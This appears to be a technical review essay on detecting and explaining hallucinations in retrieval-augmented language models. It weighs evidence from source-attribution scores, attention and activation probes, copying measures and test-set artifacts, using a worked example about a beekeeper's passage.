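Changing the source text makes it possible to test what ReDeEP's two scores respond to. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, took trivia questions with supporting documents and made two altered versions of each document. In one, a language model replaced the right answer with a wrong one. The other was a document from an unrelated question. Accuracy here means agreement with the true answer:

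| Model | No document | Correct | False | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.73 |

False documents pulled the models away from right answers. The team then scaled the parametric and source scores to the same average and subtracted the parametric score from the source score. Across four Llama and Qwen models, the difference was higher with the correct document than with the false one in 79% of cases, and higher than with the irrelevant one in 84%. The team also asked the models how confident they were, and the stated confidence was higher with the correct document than with the false one in only about 20% of cases. That figure is far below half, perhaps because the models often gave the same confidence for both, and ties count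 as failures.

The result for irrelevant documents fits a measure of source use, but the result for false documents is harder to explain. An answer that repeats a false document is grounded, so the score should be about as high as with the correct document whenever the model follows the text. The models sometimes kept to the true answer instead, which would lower the average. Alternatively, the score may partly reflect whether the document agrees with what the model learned in training, rather than whether it supports the answer. Comparing only the cases where the model repeated the false answer would separate these explanations.

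This experiment changes only the document in the prompt, so it shows that the document affects the scores. It doesn't test whether the heads and layers the scores are based on cause the errors.

In the examples Liu and colleagues inspected, uninformative words tended to have lower source scores, and the first words of an answer had higher parametric scores than later ones. A short answer would therefore have a higher average parametric score even if nothing in it came from memory, and a wordy one would have a lower average source score. Neither ReDeEP's formula nor Liu and colleagues' version corrects for these effects.

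### Tracing an answer back through the whole model

Attention weights describe one step at one head. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses layer-wise relevance propagation to trace each answer token back through all the layers. This method starts with the model's output for a token and divides it among the inputs of the last layer according to how much each contributed. It repeats this division layer by layer, keeping the total constant, until every earlier token has a share.

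They then combine these shares into links between fragments of text, typically a sentence or a line. The method keeps only content words, because function words such as "the" and "of" would add noise. For each content word in an earlier fragment, it averages the shares that word receives from the content words in the answer fragment. The largest of these averages is the strength of the link between the two fragments. One version keeps only the links before the biggest drop in strength. With strengths of 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, it would keep the first two.

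In the resulting graphs, hallucinated fragments depended more on earlier parts of the answer and less on the source than faithful ones did. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model treats a phrase that should carry information from the source as connecting text, which normally follows from the words just before it. In Ada's case, "where the Rhône meets the Seine" would follow from "Lyon" in the answer and depend little on the passage about bees.

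This result agrees with the main idea behind the lookback ratio, and the method used here also accounts for the feed-forward layers and for what each head passes on. But the shares are still estimates of which words the output depended on, because the method calculates them from an unaltered model and doesn't remove any words to see whether the output changes.

The detector built on these graphs gives each answer fragment, together with the fragments linked to it, to a smaller language model already trained extensively to judge whether two texts agree. That model can recognize a conflict from the words, so good detection also does not by itself confirm that hallucinated fragments depend less on the source. A fairer test would use only the strengths of the links, not the text.

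## Are hallucinations superficial rephrasing or failed reasoning?

Superficial rephrasing explains the published evidence poorly. Most unsupported text in RAGTruth adds information that is not in the source, and models that copy more from the source tend to hallucinate less. Failed reasoning explains some errors, and what the model learned in training probably explains more. But no experiment has separated these explanations from one another or from the effects of answer length.

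### The lazy-computation hypothesis

Oblovatny and colleagues proposed the rephrasing idea in June 2025 to explain why they had found hallucinated answers closer to their prompts than grounded ones. They suggested that to answer correctly, a model has to work something out from the prompt, which moves its activations away from the prompt's. In their account, a model that hallucinates takes a "lazy" route and rewords the prompt, so its activations stay close to the prompt's. The 2026 version of the paper reports larger distances for hallucinated answers and drops the idea.

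The hypothesis combines a claim about wording (hallucinated answers reword the prompt more than grounded ones do) with a claim about computation (the model does less work to produce them). The smaller distance was the main evidence for both. The team also compared how much of the source each kind of answer repeats, using Llama 2 7B's answers and a measure called ROUGE-L precision:

ROUGE-L precision = (longest series of answer words that the source contains in the same order) / (words in the answer)

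Other words may come between the matching ones. These are the values for four answers about Ada's bees:

| Answer | Supported | Matching words | ROUGE-L precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada keeps her bees on the roof of a bakery in Lyon. | Yes | 12 of 12 | 1.00 |
| Her hives sit on top of a bread shop in Lyon. | Yes | 6 of 11 | 0.55 |
| Ada keeps her bees in the bakery on Saturdays. | No | 9 of 9 | 1.00 |
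| Ada keeps her bees on the roof of a bakery in Lyon, where the Rhône meets the Seine. | No | 13 of 18 | 0.72 |

The bread-shop answer, the only pure rewording of the four, has the lowest score. Five of its six matching words are "her", "on", "of", "a" and "in", which would appear in almost any long source.

ROUGE-L precision was similar for hallucinated and grounded answers, so it doesn't suggest that hallucinated answers reword the prompt more. At most, this rules out literal copying as the reason for the hallucinated answers' smaller distance. A lack of reasoning could still explain it, but so could answer length, style or vocabulary.

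The team also did not measure how much computation went into an answer. Llama 2 runs every token through all its layers, so it does nearly the same arithmetic whether it is copying a name or drawing a conclusion. "Less work" would have to mean something narrower, such as fewer changes to the predicted word between layers, which needs a separate measurement.

### Four accounts and what they predict

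A model may give a wrong answer because it doesn't reason or because it reasons incorrectly. Suppose a passage says that Ada took 14 kilograms of honey from two hives, and the question is "How much honey did each hive give on average?" The correct answer is 7 kilograms. A model that answers "14 kilograms" may have just reused the passage's figure. One that answers "16 kilograms" has found both numbers but added them instead of dividing.

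A third possibility is that the model fills in details from parametric knowledge, for example by answering "20 kilograms" because it has read that figure about other hives. The fourth is that answers that are longer or in a different format lie at a different distance from the prompt and also happen to contain more hallucinations, which would explain the distance more than the error.

| Account | Overlap with the source | Distance from the prompt | Attention to the source | Harder questions |
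|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy rewording | Same content, in the same or similar words | Smaller than for correct inferences | High, on passages that resemble the question | More errors, still close to the source's content |
| Failed reasoning | About the same as in correct inferences | About the same as for correct inferences | High, on several passages | More errors with each extra step |
| Filling in from memory | Low in the added words | Larger | Low while the model writes the added words | More errors where the source lacks the answer, whatever the number of steps |
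| Length or format | Varies with length and format | Larger or smaller, but no difference at equal length and format | Varies with length and format | More errors only if the answers get longer |

The last column barely separates the first two accounts, since a shortcut also fails more often when the question needs several steps. The text of an error can be ambiguous too. "Ada keeps her bees in the bakery on Saturdays" might come from reusing nearby words or from a failed attempt to combine two sentences. The length account is compatible with any of the others, because length could cause the distance while something else causes the mistake.

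### Most unsupported text is added, not reworded

Rewording a source cannot by itself add a fact that the source lacks. RAGTruth's annotators labelled each unsupported passage either as a conflict with the source or as "baseless", meaning that the source contains nothing about it. The counts in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) total about 40,800 baseless tokens and 8,500 conflicting ones, so 83% of the hallucinated text adds information that isn't in the source. The memory account predicts this most directly. Some additions may instead be unwarranted conclusions from the source, which would count as failed reasoning, but the labels don't distinguish these from additions that come from memory.

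The paper also tests a detector that compares the representations of answer tokens with those of the input and flags tokens that match poorly. It caught 76% of the evident baseless tokens and 83% of the subtle ones, but only 16% of evident conflicts and 18% of subtle ones. According to the paper, baseless content is easier to detect because it often includes information missing from the input, which makes its representations distinctive.

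If distance from the prompt behaves the same way, the number of additions and conflicts in a test set could affect whether hallucinated answers as a group lie closer to the prompt or further from it than grounded answers, even if the model stayed the same.

*Beyond Binary Detection* measures wording in its pairs of answers about financial filings by computing the share of each answer's three-word phrases that also appear in the source. The median was 0.338 for hallucinated answers and 0.545 for faithful ones. The middle half of the hallucinated answers scored between 0.241 and 0.453, so few were close to verbatim. The faithful answers formed two clusters. A quarter scored 0.908 or more, close to direct quotation, and another quarter scored 0.150 or less.

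These figures are evidence against the idea that hallucinated answers mostly repeat the source word for word. They are weaker evidence against rewording, because rewording also removes three-word phrases shared with the source. The bread-shop answer, for example, shares none with Ada's passage. By this measure, a faithful answer can look as unconnected to its source as an invented one, as the lower cluster shows.

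At least a quarter of the faithful answers had no more than two words, too few to contain a three-word phrase, so how those answers are treated affects the result of the comparison. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the hallucinated answers on purpose, and their wording may differ from that of errors it makes unprompted.

The gap shrank when the researchers had a model make specific kinds of errors and then checked that each error was real. Average overlap was 0.271 for the confirmed hallucinations and 0.321 for the attempts that were faithful. Many of the errors were small edits to a correct answer. Answers with a wrong number or name averaged about 50 words and kept much of the original, while "reasoning hallucinations" were insertions of nearly 90 words. Overlap with the source depends heavily on the kind of error, so a single average for "hallucinated answers" hides these differences.

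### Does more copying mean fewer hallucinations?

If hallucinations came from staying too close to the source, models that copy more should hallucinate more. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, found the reverse among the six models in RAGTruth, using 839 of the everyday questions. They measured copying in two ways, where |f| is the length of a copied fragment and |A| the length of the answer:

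coverage = Σ |f| / |A|

density = Σ |f|² / |A|

Squaring gives long fragments more weight. A ten-word answer with two copied fragments of four words each has a coverage of 0.8 and a density of 3.2. Another ten-word answer with a single copied fragment of eight words has the same coverage but a density of 6.4. Models with higher coverage and density had fewer hallucinated words.

Six models are a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides how much they copy. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) links their very different hallucination rates to their general capability. A more capable model may both quote more and make fewer mistakes, even if quoting doesn't itself prevent mistakes.

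Changing how much one model copies is a better test. Long and colleagues did this by prompting four models, from Mistral 7B to DeepSeek-V3. One prompt allowed the model only to select and order sentences from the source. Another had it draft an answer and revise it until it copied enough. An automatic checker then scored how well the source supported each answer. On RAGTruth, scores across the four models ranged from 75 to 91 with the sentence-ordering prompt and from 77 to 82 with the revision prompt, compared with 62 to 74 for the better of two ordinary prompts.

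An answer made of sentences copied from the source will score well on such a check, even if it doesn't answer the question. If the question is where Ada keeps her bees, "In June she took 14 kilograms of honey from two hives" would score perfectly. The result shows that copying keeps out unsupported content, which is nearly true by definition, but it doesn't show whether copying helps a model get the answer right.

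The team's training experiment is more relevant to that question. They trained three models to prefer answers that copy heavily from the source, using only 365 questions with their sources. They then tested the models on FaithEval, where the source contradicts common knowledge and the right answer follows the source. Llama 3 8B reached 92.8%, compared with 80.2% for the best competing method. The training also raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 71.2% to 91.9% on the multi-step questions in ConFiQA, a test set about conflicts between source and memory, even with unaltered sources.

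This is hard to reconcile with the idea that hallucinations come from an easy reliance on the prompt. However, the models learned from the training examples which conclusions to draw, as well as how to copy. Where the right answer was available, the researchers added it to the preferred response and added wrong answers to other responses.

To see what training had changed, Long and colleagues ran each model with and without the source. They classed words that occur in the source as contextual, and words that the model favoured without the source as parametric. After training, the models relied more on contextual words and less on parametric ones. In a two-dimensional map of hidden states, the states for contextual words had barely moved, while those for parametric words had moved a good deal. The team concluded that the training mainly lowers the model's confidence in its own memory. The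 result fits the memory account, although such maps can distort distances, and a word's presence in the source doesn't prove that the model took it from there.

### The shortcut that leads to the right answer

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, looked for shortcuts in a model's attention. They gave Llama 2 7B 5,000 questions about films, each with a list of up to 20 facts such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". For every answer they computed two scores:

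- Shortcut reliance is the attention that answer tokens give to the facts on the shortest path from the question to the correct answer, minus their attention to everything else, averaged over all heads.
- Alignment is the cosine similarity between an answer token's hidden state, near the end of the model, and the most similar supporting fact, averaged over the answer.

Hallucinated answers had higher shortcut reliance (t = 3.31) and lower alignment (t = 10.96). With 5,000 answers, even a tiny difference can give a large t-value, so the effect size is more informative. For two groups of equal size, it is

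d = 2t / √N

This gives effects of 2 × 3.31 / 70.7 = 0.09 standard deviations for shortcut reliance and 0.31 for alignment. But the groups were far from equal, because only about 12% of the answers were hallucinated. With 600 hallucinated and 4,400 other answers, the same t-values imply effects of about 0.14 and 0.48. If the scores are normally distributed, those effects correspond to AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.63. The paper's own detectors reached 0.55 and 0.63 when they used one score at a time.

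So shortcut reliance hardly distinguishes the two kinds of answer, and "shortcut" is a questionable name. The researchers found the path by searching for a connection to the known correct answer, so for a question about when *Conspiracy* came out, the "shortcut" is the fact that gives the year. A careful reader would attend to that fact too. The model attends to it slightly more when it answers wrongly, which looks more like a failure to use evidence it had found than like reliance on a shortcut. Sun and colleagues proposed the same explanation for RAGTruth.

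The alignment result is more solid and counts against superficial rephrasing, since hallucinated answers were less similar inside the model to the evidence. But the labels limit this conclusion, because the team marked an answer as hallucinated when it shared too few words with the reference answer. An answer that copied a different fact from the list would count as hallucinated, even though the source contains that fact.

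Li, Han and colleagues also divided the answers into four groups by high or low scores. These are the hallucination rates, with questions that need two linked facts for comparison:

| Shortcut reliance | Alignment | One fact needed | Two facts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% |
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% |

The model made more errors overall on questions that needed two facts, as we would expect from either easy rewording or failed reasoning. In the worst group for one-fact questions, attention spread beyond the path to the answer, whereas in the worst group for two-fact questions, it concentrated on that path. Because the pattern differed between the tasks, a general tendency to take shortcuts doesn't describe these results well. The researchers only observed the model, and they say interventions would be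 needed to establish causes.

### Do wrong answers take less computation?

Researchers have since developed measures of the internal work that the June 2025 paper did not cover. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit lens to find the layer at which the prediction for each token settles near its final form. A token counts as "deep-thinking" if its prediction settles only in about the last 15% of the layers. An answer's score is the share of its tokens that are deep-thinking.

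On competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, answers with a higher share were more often correct. The correlation averaged 0.69 across 32 combinations of model and test set and was positive in 30. Longer answers tended to be less accurate, with an average correlation of −0.59 between the number of tokens and accuracy. The researchers calculated both figures from the average accuracy of five groups of answers, which makes a relationship look much stronger than it is for individual answers.

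The lazy-computation hypothesis predicts that hallucinated answers to questions about a source will have fewer deep-thinking tokens than grounded ones. Chen and colleagues did not test this, because their questions came without sources. Wordy answers also score low on this measure, whatever the model did, because words like "and" and "is" tend to settle early. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the measure marks a large fraction of all tokens as deep-thinking and is a weak signal by itself.

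*Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly treats a reasoning step as shallow pattern matching if the predicted words hardly change in the late layers. As support, it uses arithmetic problems with irrelevant remarks added, which often mislead models that rely on surface patterns.

But on RAGTruth, Sun and colleagues had found that the later feed-forward layers changed Llama 2 7B's predictions more in hallucinated answers than in grounded ones. They interpreted these changes as parametric knowledge. The finding doesn't support the lazy-computation hypothesis under either interpretation of the changes. If large late changes mean reasoning, the model reasoned more in its hallucinated answers, contrary to the hypothesis. If they mean memory, the finding supports the third account.

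Letting a model reason at length before it answers is another way to vary effort. In *HalluWorld* (2026), extended thinking reduced errors on questions the model could answer directly from the supplied context, from 2.8% to 1.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.7% to 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. But it increased errors on questions about what would happen next, from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus. The researchers suggest that a longer chain of reasoning gives the model more chances to invent an intermediate step. Lack of effort may therefore explain errors on the first kind of question, but errors on the second look like failed reasoning.

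Recent models sometimes follow a familiar pattern instead of the text they are given. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests whether models can choose the maintenance action that follows from a rule about industrial equipment. The researchers reversed the comparisons in each rule, so that "above" became "below", and added "None of the above" as the new correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the originally correct action 63% of the time and "None of the above" 21% of the time. This is the best evidence here that superficial similarity can lead to wrong answers, since the altered rule looks almost the same as the original. Memory could also contribute, because the original action may be what engineers usually do with that machine.

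Shallow processing can also produce right answers, which undermines the hypothesis's starting assumption. To answer "Where does Ada keep her bees?", a model only needs to find and copy a phrase. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that matching familiar patterns is often the more suitable method for everyday questions about cause and effect.

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, show the same separation in a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained to solve equations. One version learned to write out the current equation after every step, and another learned to list only the steps. When each step had a 30% chance of being replaced with a random one, the first version got 190 answers right and the second got 428. At least one random step came before 34% of the first version's right answers and 79% of the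 second's, so the second version's answers evidently depended little on the steps it had written.

A right answer does not guarantee a faithful explanation either. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that small reasoning models answering from a supplied text made more unsupported statements in their reasoning than in their final answers, and that correct answers often followed unfaithful reasoning. Any experiment meant to tell the accounts apart therefore has to vary correctness and depth of processing separately.

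### The missing experiment

A suitable design would cross two kinds of question with correct and incorrect answers. For each passage, researchers would write one question that the model can answer by copying ("How much honey did Ada take in June?") and one that requires an inference ("How much honey did each hive give on average?"). They would ask the model for a single sentence of ten to fifteen words and sample many answers.

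The only useful questions would be those the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. For each question, researchers could pair a correct answer with an incorrect one that has the same number of tokens. Both answers would then come from the same model and share a prompt, difficulty, format and length. The researchers would measure the distance to the source at every head, using one kernel chosen in advance.

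| Result at equal length | Account it favours |
|---|---|
| Correct inferences lie far from the source, while wrong ones lie as near as copied answers | Easy rewording |
| Correct and wrong inferences lie equally far from the source, and both lie further than copied answers | Failed reasoning |
| Wrong answers lie further from the source than correct ones, for both kinds of question | Filling in from memory |
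| A gap between correct and wrong answers appears at free length but vanishes in the matched pairs | Length or format |

The most specific prediction comes from easy rewording, which implies that the gap between correct and wrong answers should appear for inference questions but not for copying questions. With *n* answers in each of the four cells (correct or wrong, inference or copying), the standard error of the difference between the two gaps is about 2/√n standard deviations. At 400 answers per cell it is 0.1, so a difference of 0.3 would stand out. Researchers would need more answers if they collected several per question, because answers to the same question tend to resemble one another.

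Distances alone could not establish failed reasoning, because the second result would also occur if distance were unrelated to errors. The wrong answers would provide more evidence. For the question about the hives, "14 kilograms" suggests that the model reused the passage, and "16 kilograms" suggests that it calculated wrongly. To identify answers from memory, researchers could ask the same questions without the passage. If the errors come from memory, the wrong answers given with the passage should match those given without it more often than they match answers to similar questions about other beekeepers.

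## Do activations register support from the source, or only recall from memory?

Activations seem to show how a model produced an answer more reliably than whether the answer is right. If so, a wrong answer produced by the same process as right answers will have similar activations. Most of the evidence comes from closed-book questions, which models answer from memory. It applies only partly to answers based on a source. In those answers, a model can recall a true fact that the source doesn't support, and misreading a passage may produce the same activations as reading it correctly.

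### Two kinds of closed-book hallucination

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, concluded that hidden states encode patterns of recall, not truthfulness. The current version, retitled *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, makes the weaker claim that hidden states mainly reflect recall. In both versions, "hallucination" means an answer that is false about the world.

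Their example is the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The right answer is Honolulu, but Obama and Chicago often occur together in training text, so a model may answer "Chicago". The same association would help it correctly answer where Obama taught law. A model that has learned nothing about someone named Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. The team calls errors like "Chicago" associated hallucinations and errors like "Portland" unassociated ones.

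Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each answered 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. The team left out birthplaces because an answer could name a city, a state or a country.

To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the person's name and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed. A hallucination counted as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. Suppose that average is 0.3. If blocking "Barack Obama" changes the predictions by 0.45, the wrong answer "Chicago" is associated. If blocking "Brenda Johnston" changes them by 0.05, the wrong answer "Portland" is unassociated. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

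Associated hallucinations mostly concerned well-known people. They made up about 1% of Llama's wrong answers about the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, and about 29% of its wrong answers about those with the most.

### Do correct answers and associated hallucinations share a process?

The team then altered the model at different layers to see which parts affected its predictions. They corrupted the hidden states of the person's name, blocked attention from the last token of the prompt to the name, or corrupted the hidden state of the last token. For correct answers, the name's hidden states mattered in the early layers, the attention in the middle layers, and the last token's hidden state in the later layers. Associated hallucinations followed the same pattern, but the interventions had much less effect on unassociated ones.

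Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the attention result is expected, because they used the same kind of blocking to assign the labels. They treat the other two interventions as independent confirmation. But the name's hidden states can influence the last token only through attention, so if blocking that attention changes an answer, corrupting the information it carries will probably change the answer too.

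The positions of the hidden states are better evidence. At layer 25 of Llama 3 8B, the last-token states for different questions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 when the answers were correct or were associated hallucinations, and about 0.5 when they were unassociated hallucinations. The team attributes the higher similarity to the questions' shared wording, which the last token's state mostly reflects when little information about the person reaches it.

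They also computed the silhouette coefficient, which is near 1 when two groups form separate clusters and near 0 when they overlap. For Llama, it was 0.40 between correct answers and unassociated hallucinations, but only 0.002 between correct answers and associated ones. These scores compare states from different questions, taken at the end of the prompt before the model has written anything, so they don't show whether a hallucinated answer lies closer to its prompt.

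### Detectors find one kind much more easily

The team tested several detectors on each kind of hallucination separately, always against correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3 8B:

| What the detector uses | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
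| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Mistral 7B's last-token states gave similar results, at 0.92 and 0.63. Using page views instead of activations gives 0.87, so a probe could detect most unassociated hallucinations just by identifying obscure people.

The labelling may also exaggerate the contrast. The divergence is large if a model is confident of one name when it can attend to the person but spreads its predictions over many names when it can't, and small if its predictions are spread out either way. Sorting wrong answers by divergence therefore partly sorts them by confidence, which would help explain why the answer's probability is useful for only one of the groups.

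The overlap is also incomplete. Each test used 200 correct answers and 200 hallucinations, so by chance, scores would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.03, and 0.69 is far above that. The last-token state therefore holds some information that distinguishes associated hallucinations from correct answers, which is why the later title is more accurate than the first.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports controlled experiments on hallucinations caused by spurious correlations. These hallucinations were often confident, and they were hard to detect with either confidence scores or internal-state probes. Larger models still produced them.

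### A different response to false answers

Earlier work had suggested that models do respond differently to false answers. In 2024, Duan and colleagues compared three final-layer hidden states from Llama 2 models: one at the end of a question (s₁), one after a supplied false answer (s₂) and one after a supplied correct answer (s₃). They defined an "awareness score" as

cos(s₁, s₂) − cos(s₁, s₃)

A positive score means the correct answer moved the state further from the question than the false answer did. On TruthfulQA, the average was 0.051 for Llama 2 7B, 0.039 for the 13B model and 0.035 for the 7B chat model. The 7B result was highly significant, but the average was only about 0.37 standard deviations above zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 65% of questions had a positive score.

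Calling this difference "awareness" overstates it, because the score depends on more than whether the answers are true. When the researchers placed a statement that Llama 2 7B was an expert before the correct answers and a statement that it had little expertise before the false ones, the average rose to 0.098. When they swapped the two statements, the average fell to 0.012, even though the answers were the same.

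The team also used HaluEval, where they could include or leave out the Wikipedia text for each question. This is one of the few direct comparisons between closed-book questions and questions with a source:

| Model | Average score without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.044 | 0.137 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.085 | 0.144 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | −0.162 | 0.074 |

The paper lists the chat model's −0.162 as not significant, but only because it tested for positive scores. The t-value of −23.94 is very strong evidence of a difference in the opposite direction. False answers moved this model's state further from the question than correct answers did when the text was absent, but correct answers moved it further when the text was provided. A difference measured on closed-book questions may therefore reverse when researchers add a source.

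Duan and colleagues also blocked the last token's attention to the question. This changed the final state less after false answers than after correct ones, similar to how blocking the name had less effect on unassociated hallucinations. Their average may hide a group of false answers that depend on the question as strongly as correct ones do.

### Probes on a model's own answers

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, tested whether probes for truth still work on more realistic errors. They first reproduced the results of a probe that Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023, with an average accuracy of 0.83 at the middle layer of Llama 2 7B. The probe is a small neural network trained on true and false statements. Many of the false ones were made by random substitution, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34".

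They then replaced the random errors with ones that were plausible according to the model. The probe's accuracy at that layer was 0.74 when they trained it on the old statements and 0.77 when they trained it on the new ones, so it could still tell many plausible falsehoods from truths.

The hardest test used the model's own answers to trivia questions. The team sampled ten answers per question, had GPT-4o mini label them, and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. A probe trained and tested on these answers reached an accuracy of at best 0.59 for Llama 2 7B and 0.58 for OPT 6.7B, an older Meta model. Accuracy was close to 0.5 on similar sets built from TruthfulQA and SQuAD 2.0, although those sets were small.

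The probe could not succeed by recognizing which questions were easy for the model, because the correct and false answers came from the same questions. One question produced both "Arthur was married to Guinevere" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere". Lancelot is closely associated with Guinevere, so this error looks like an associated hallucination, though Servedio and colleagues did not run the blocking test that would confirm it. Labelling mistakes and the small training set could also have lowered the accuracy.

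Liu and colleagues had more success using activations to predict whether a model's closed-book answers were correct. For the chat version of Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, always guessing "correct" was right 62% of the time. A classifier trained on hidden states from the first answer token reached 70%, and one trained on logit-lens predictions reached 78%.

These classifiers compared answers to different questions, so they could learn to recognize topics the model knew well, even if the activations did not distinguish Arthur from Lancelot. Recognizing familiar topics is useful for deciding when to search for a document, and it fits the view that activations reflect recall.

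### The same shape for both kinds of output

In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) plotted hidden states from responses to FalseCite, a collection of 82,000 false claims with invented citations. Hallucinated and other outputs traced the same horn-like shape, which seems at first to be further evidence that hallucinated outputs look normal inside a model.

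The shape is weak evidence because it follows the order of the layers. Hidden states change greatly from the first layer to the last whatever the text, which can dominate a plot even if the two kinds of output differ within each layer. The team also took all 32 layers from each non-hallucinated response but only five from each hallucinated one, choosing those whose attention correlated most with the hallucinated tokens. The share of hallucinated points in a cluster therefore depends partly on which layers it contains. GPT-4.1 supplied the labels, and it was 75.2% accurate when the team checked it on HaluEval.

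FalseCite also defines hallucination as something other than lack of support. GPT-4o mini's hallucination rate rose from 24% for claims without citations to 64% when the researchers added randomly chosen citations. But the prompt contains the false claim, so some of the answers counted as hallucinations are grounded in the prompt.

### What carries over to answers from a source

Failing to tell true recall from false recall matters less when the answer is supposed to come from a source. Ada's passage supports neither the Saône answer nor the Seine answer, so a detector that recognized recall from memory would be right to flag both.

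Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell whether an answer came from the passage or from memory in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They first asked each model about names from Wikipedia passages to find out which it already knew. They then removed the names it knew, so that it had to recall them, and left in the names it didn't know, so that it had to read them. This made the origin of each answer clear without using passages that contradict the model's memory, such as the false documents in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

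Simple linear probes scored 0.91 to 0.96 on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages reached 0.65 to 0.68, so wording explains part of the result but not most of it. The presence of a passage doesn't explain it either, because the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory when the team paired questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages.

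The probe's score fell to 0.72 (guessing would give about 0.5) when an unrelated passage contained the answer word for word. Matching words can therefore make a recalled answer look as if it came from the passage. This is a problem for a detector of unsupported answers, which should not accept "Lyon" merely because the name appears somewhere in the prompt.

Even a perfect probe of this kind would fail to catch misreadings such as "Ada keeps her bees in the bakery on Saturdays". As with "Chicago", the association is real but the relation is wrong. Blocking attention to the passage would probably change this answer as much as a correct one, so the test Cheang and colleagues used would not distinguish the two. Brink and colleagues report that many errors remained even when the model used the right source of knowledge.

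Some indirect evidence suggests that misreadings are harder to detect. The detector described earlier, which matches answer tokens with the input, caught most added content but few contradictions. Additions often come from memory, while contradictions are more likely to include misreadings. However, the detector compares representations in only one way, so there could still be a sign of misreading elsewhere in the model.

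An answer recalled from memory can also be grounded. If Ada's passage did mention that the Rhône and Saône meet in Lyon, the model might still write "Saône" from memory, and a recall detector that flagged the answer would be raising a false alarm. When memory and the passage were each enough to answer a question, Brink and colleagues' probe attributed 87% of answers to the passage, so such false alarms may be fairly uncommon.

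The table shows which unsupported answers about Ada each kind of detector would catch if it worked perfectly. The fourth answer adds an invented brother, whom the model has neither read about nor associated with Ada.

| Answer | Assumed origin | Detects falsehood | Detects recall | Detects guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| … where the Rhône meets the Saône | True fact from memory | Missed | Caught | Missed |
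| … where the Rhône meets the Seine | False association from memory | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| … in the bakery on Saturdays | Misread passage | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| … with her brother Paul | Guess | Caught | Uncertain | Caught |

The origins are assumed, because the text alone does not reveal them. Sentence encoders have similar trouble with a wrong detail in an otherwise suitable answer. The scores for source use and parametric knowledge described earlier could miss "Saturdays" for the same reason as the recall detector.

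The falsehood column is the most optimistic. *D-Score* (2026) proposes a detector based on hidden states, but it targets only unsupported claims that the model itself represents as unlikely. Such a detector would miss the Seine error if the model had learned it as a fact, and it would miss the Saturday answer if the model's reading of the passage made that answer seem likely.

A truth probe trained on closed-book answers may not work when the model is given a source. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) provides a way to measure this. It compares a model's hidden states when the model is asked to support and to refute the same statement, with and without added text. It measures how far the direction from false to true turns when the text is present, and how much the distance between the two states changes. A large turn would make a closed-book probe unreliable even if the model represented truth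 clearly in both cases, and a turn of more than 90° could make the probe score false statements above true ones.

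## How much of the difference comes from the way test sets are made?

On some test sets, most of the difference comes from how the set was made. One detector's AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when researchers replaced the prepared answers with newly generated ones. The prompt-distance studies include no similar check, but the labelling rule for SQuAD and CoQA favours short grounded answers, which could produce much of the separation between hallucinated and grounded answers on those sets.

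### Four cues that need no activations

A detector can score well by using any feature that happens to differ between the grounded and hallucinated answers. The simplest is length. If a test set's grounded answers are short, like "Lyon", and its hallucinated ones are long, like "Ada keeps her bees in a cellar in Paris, near the river", the detector can tell them apart by counting words.

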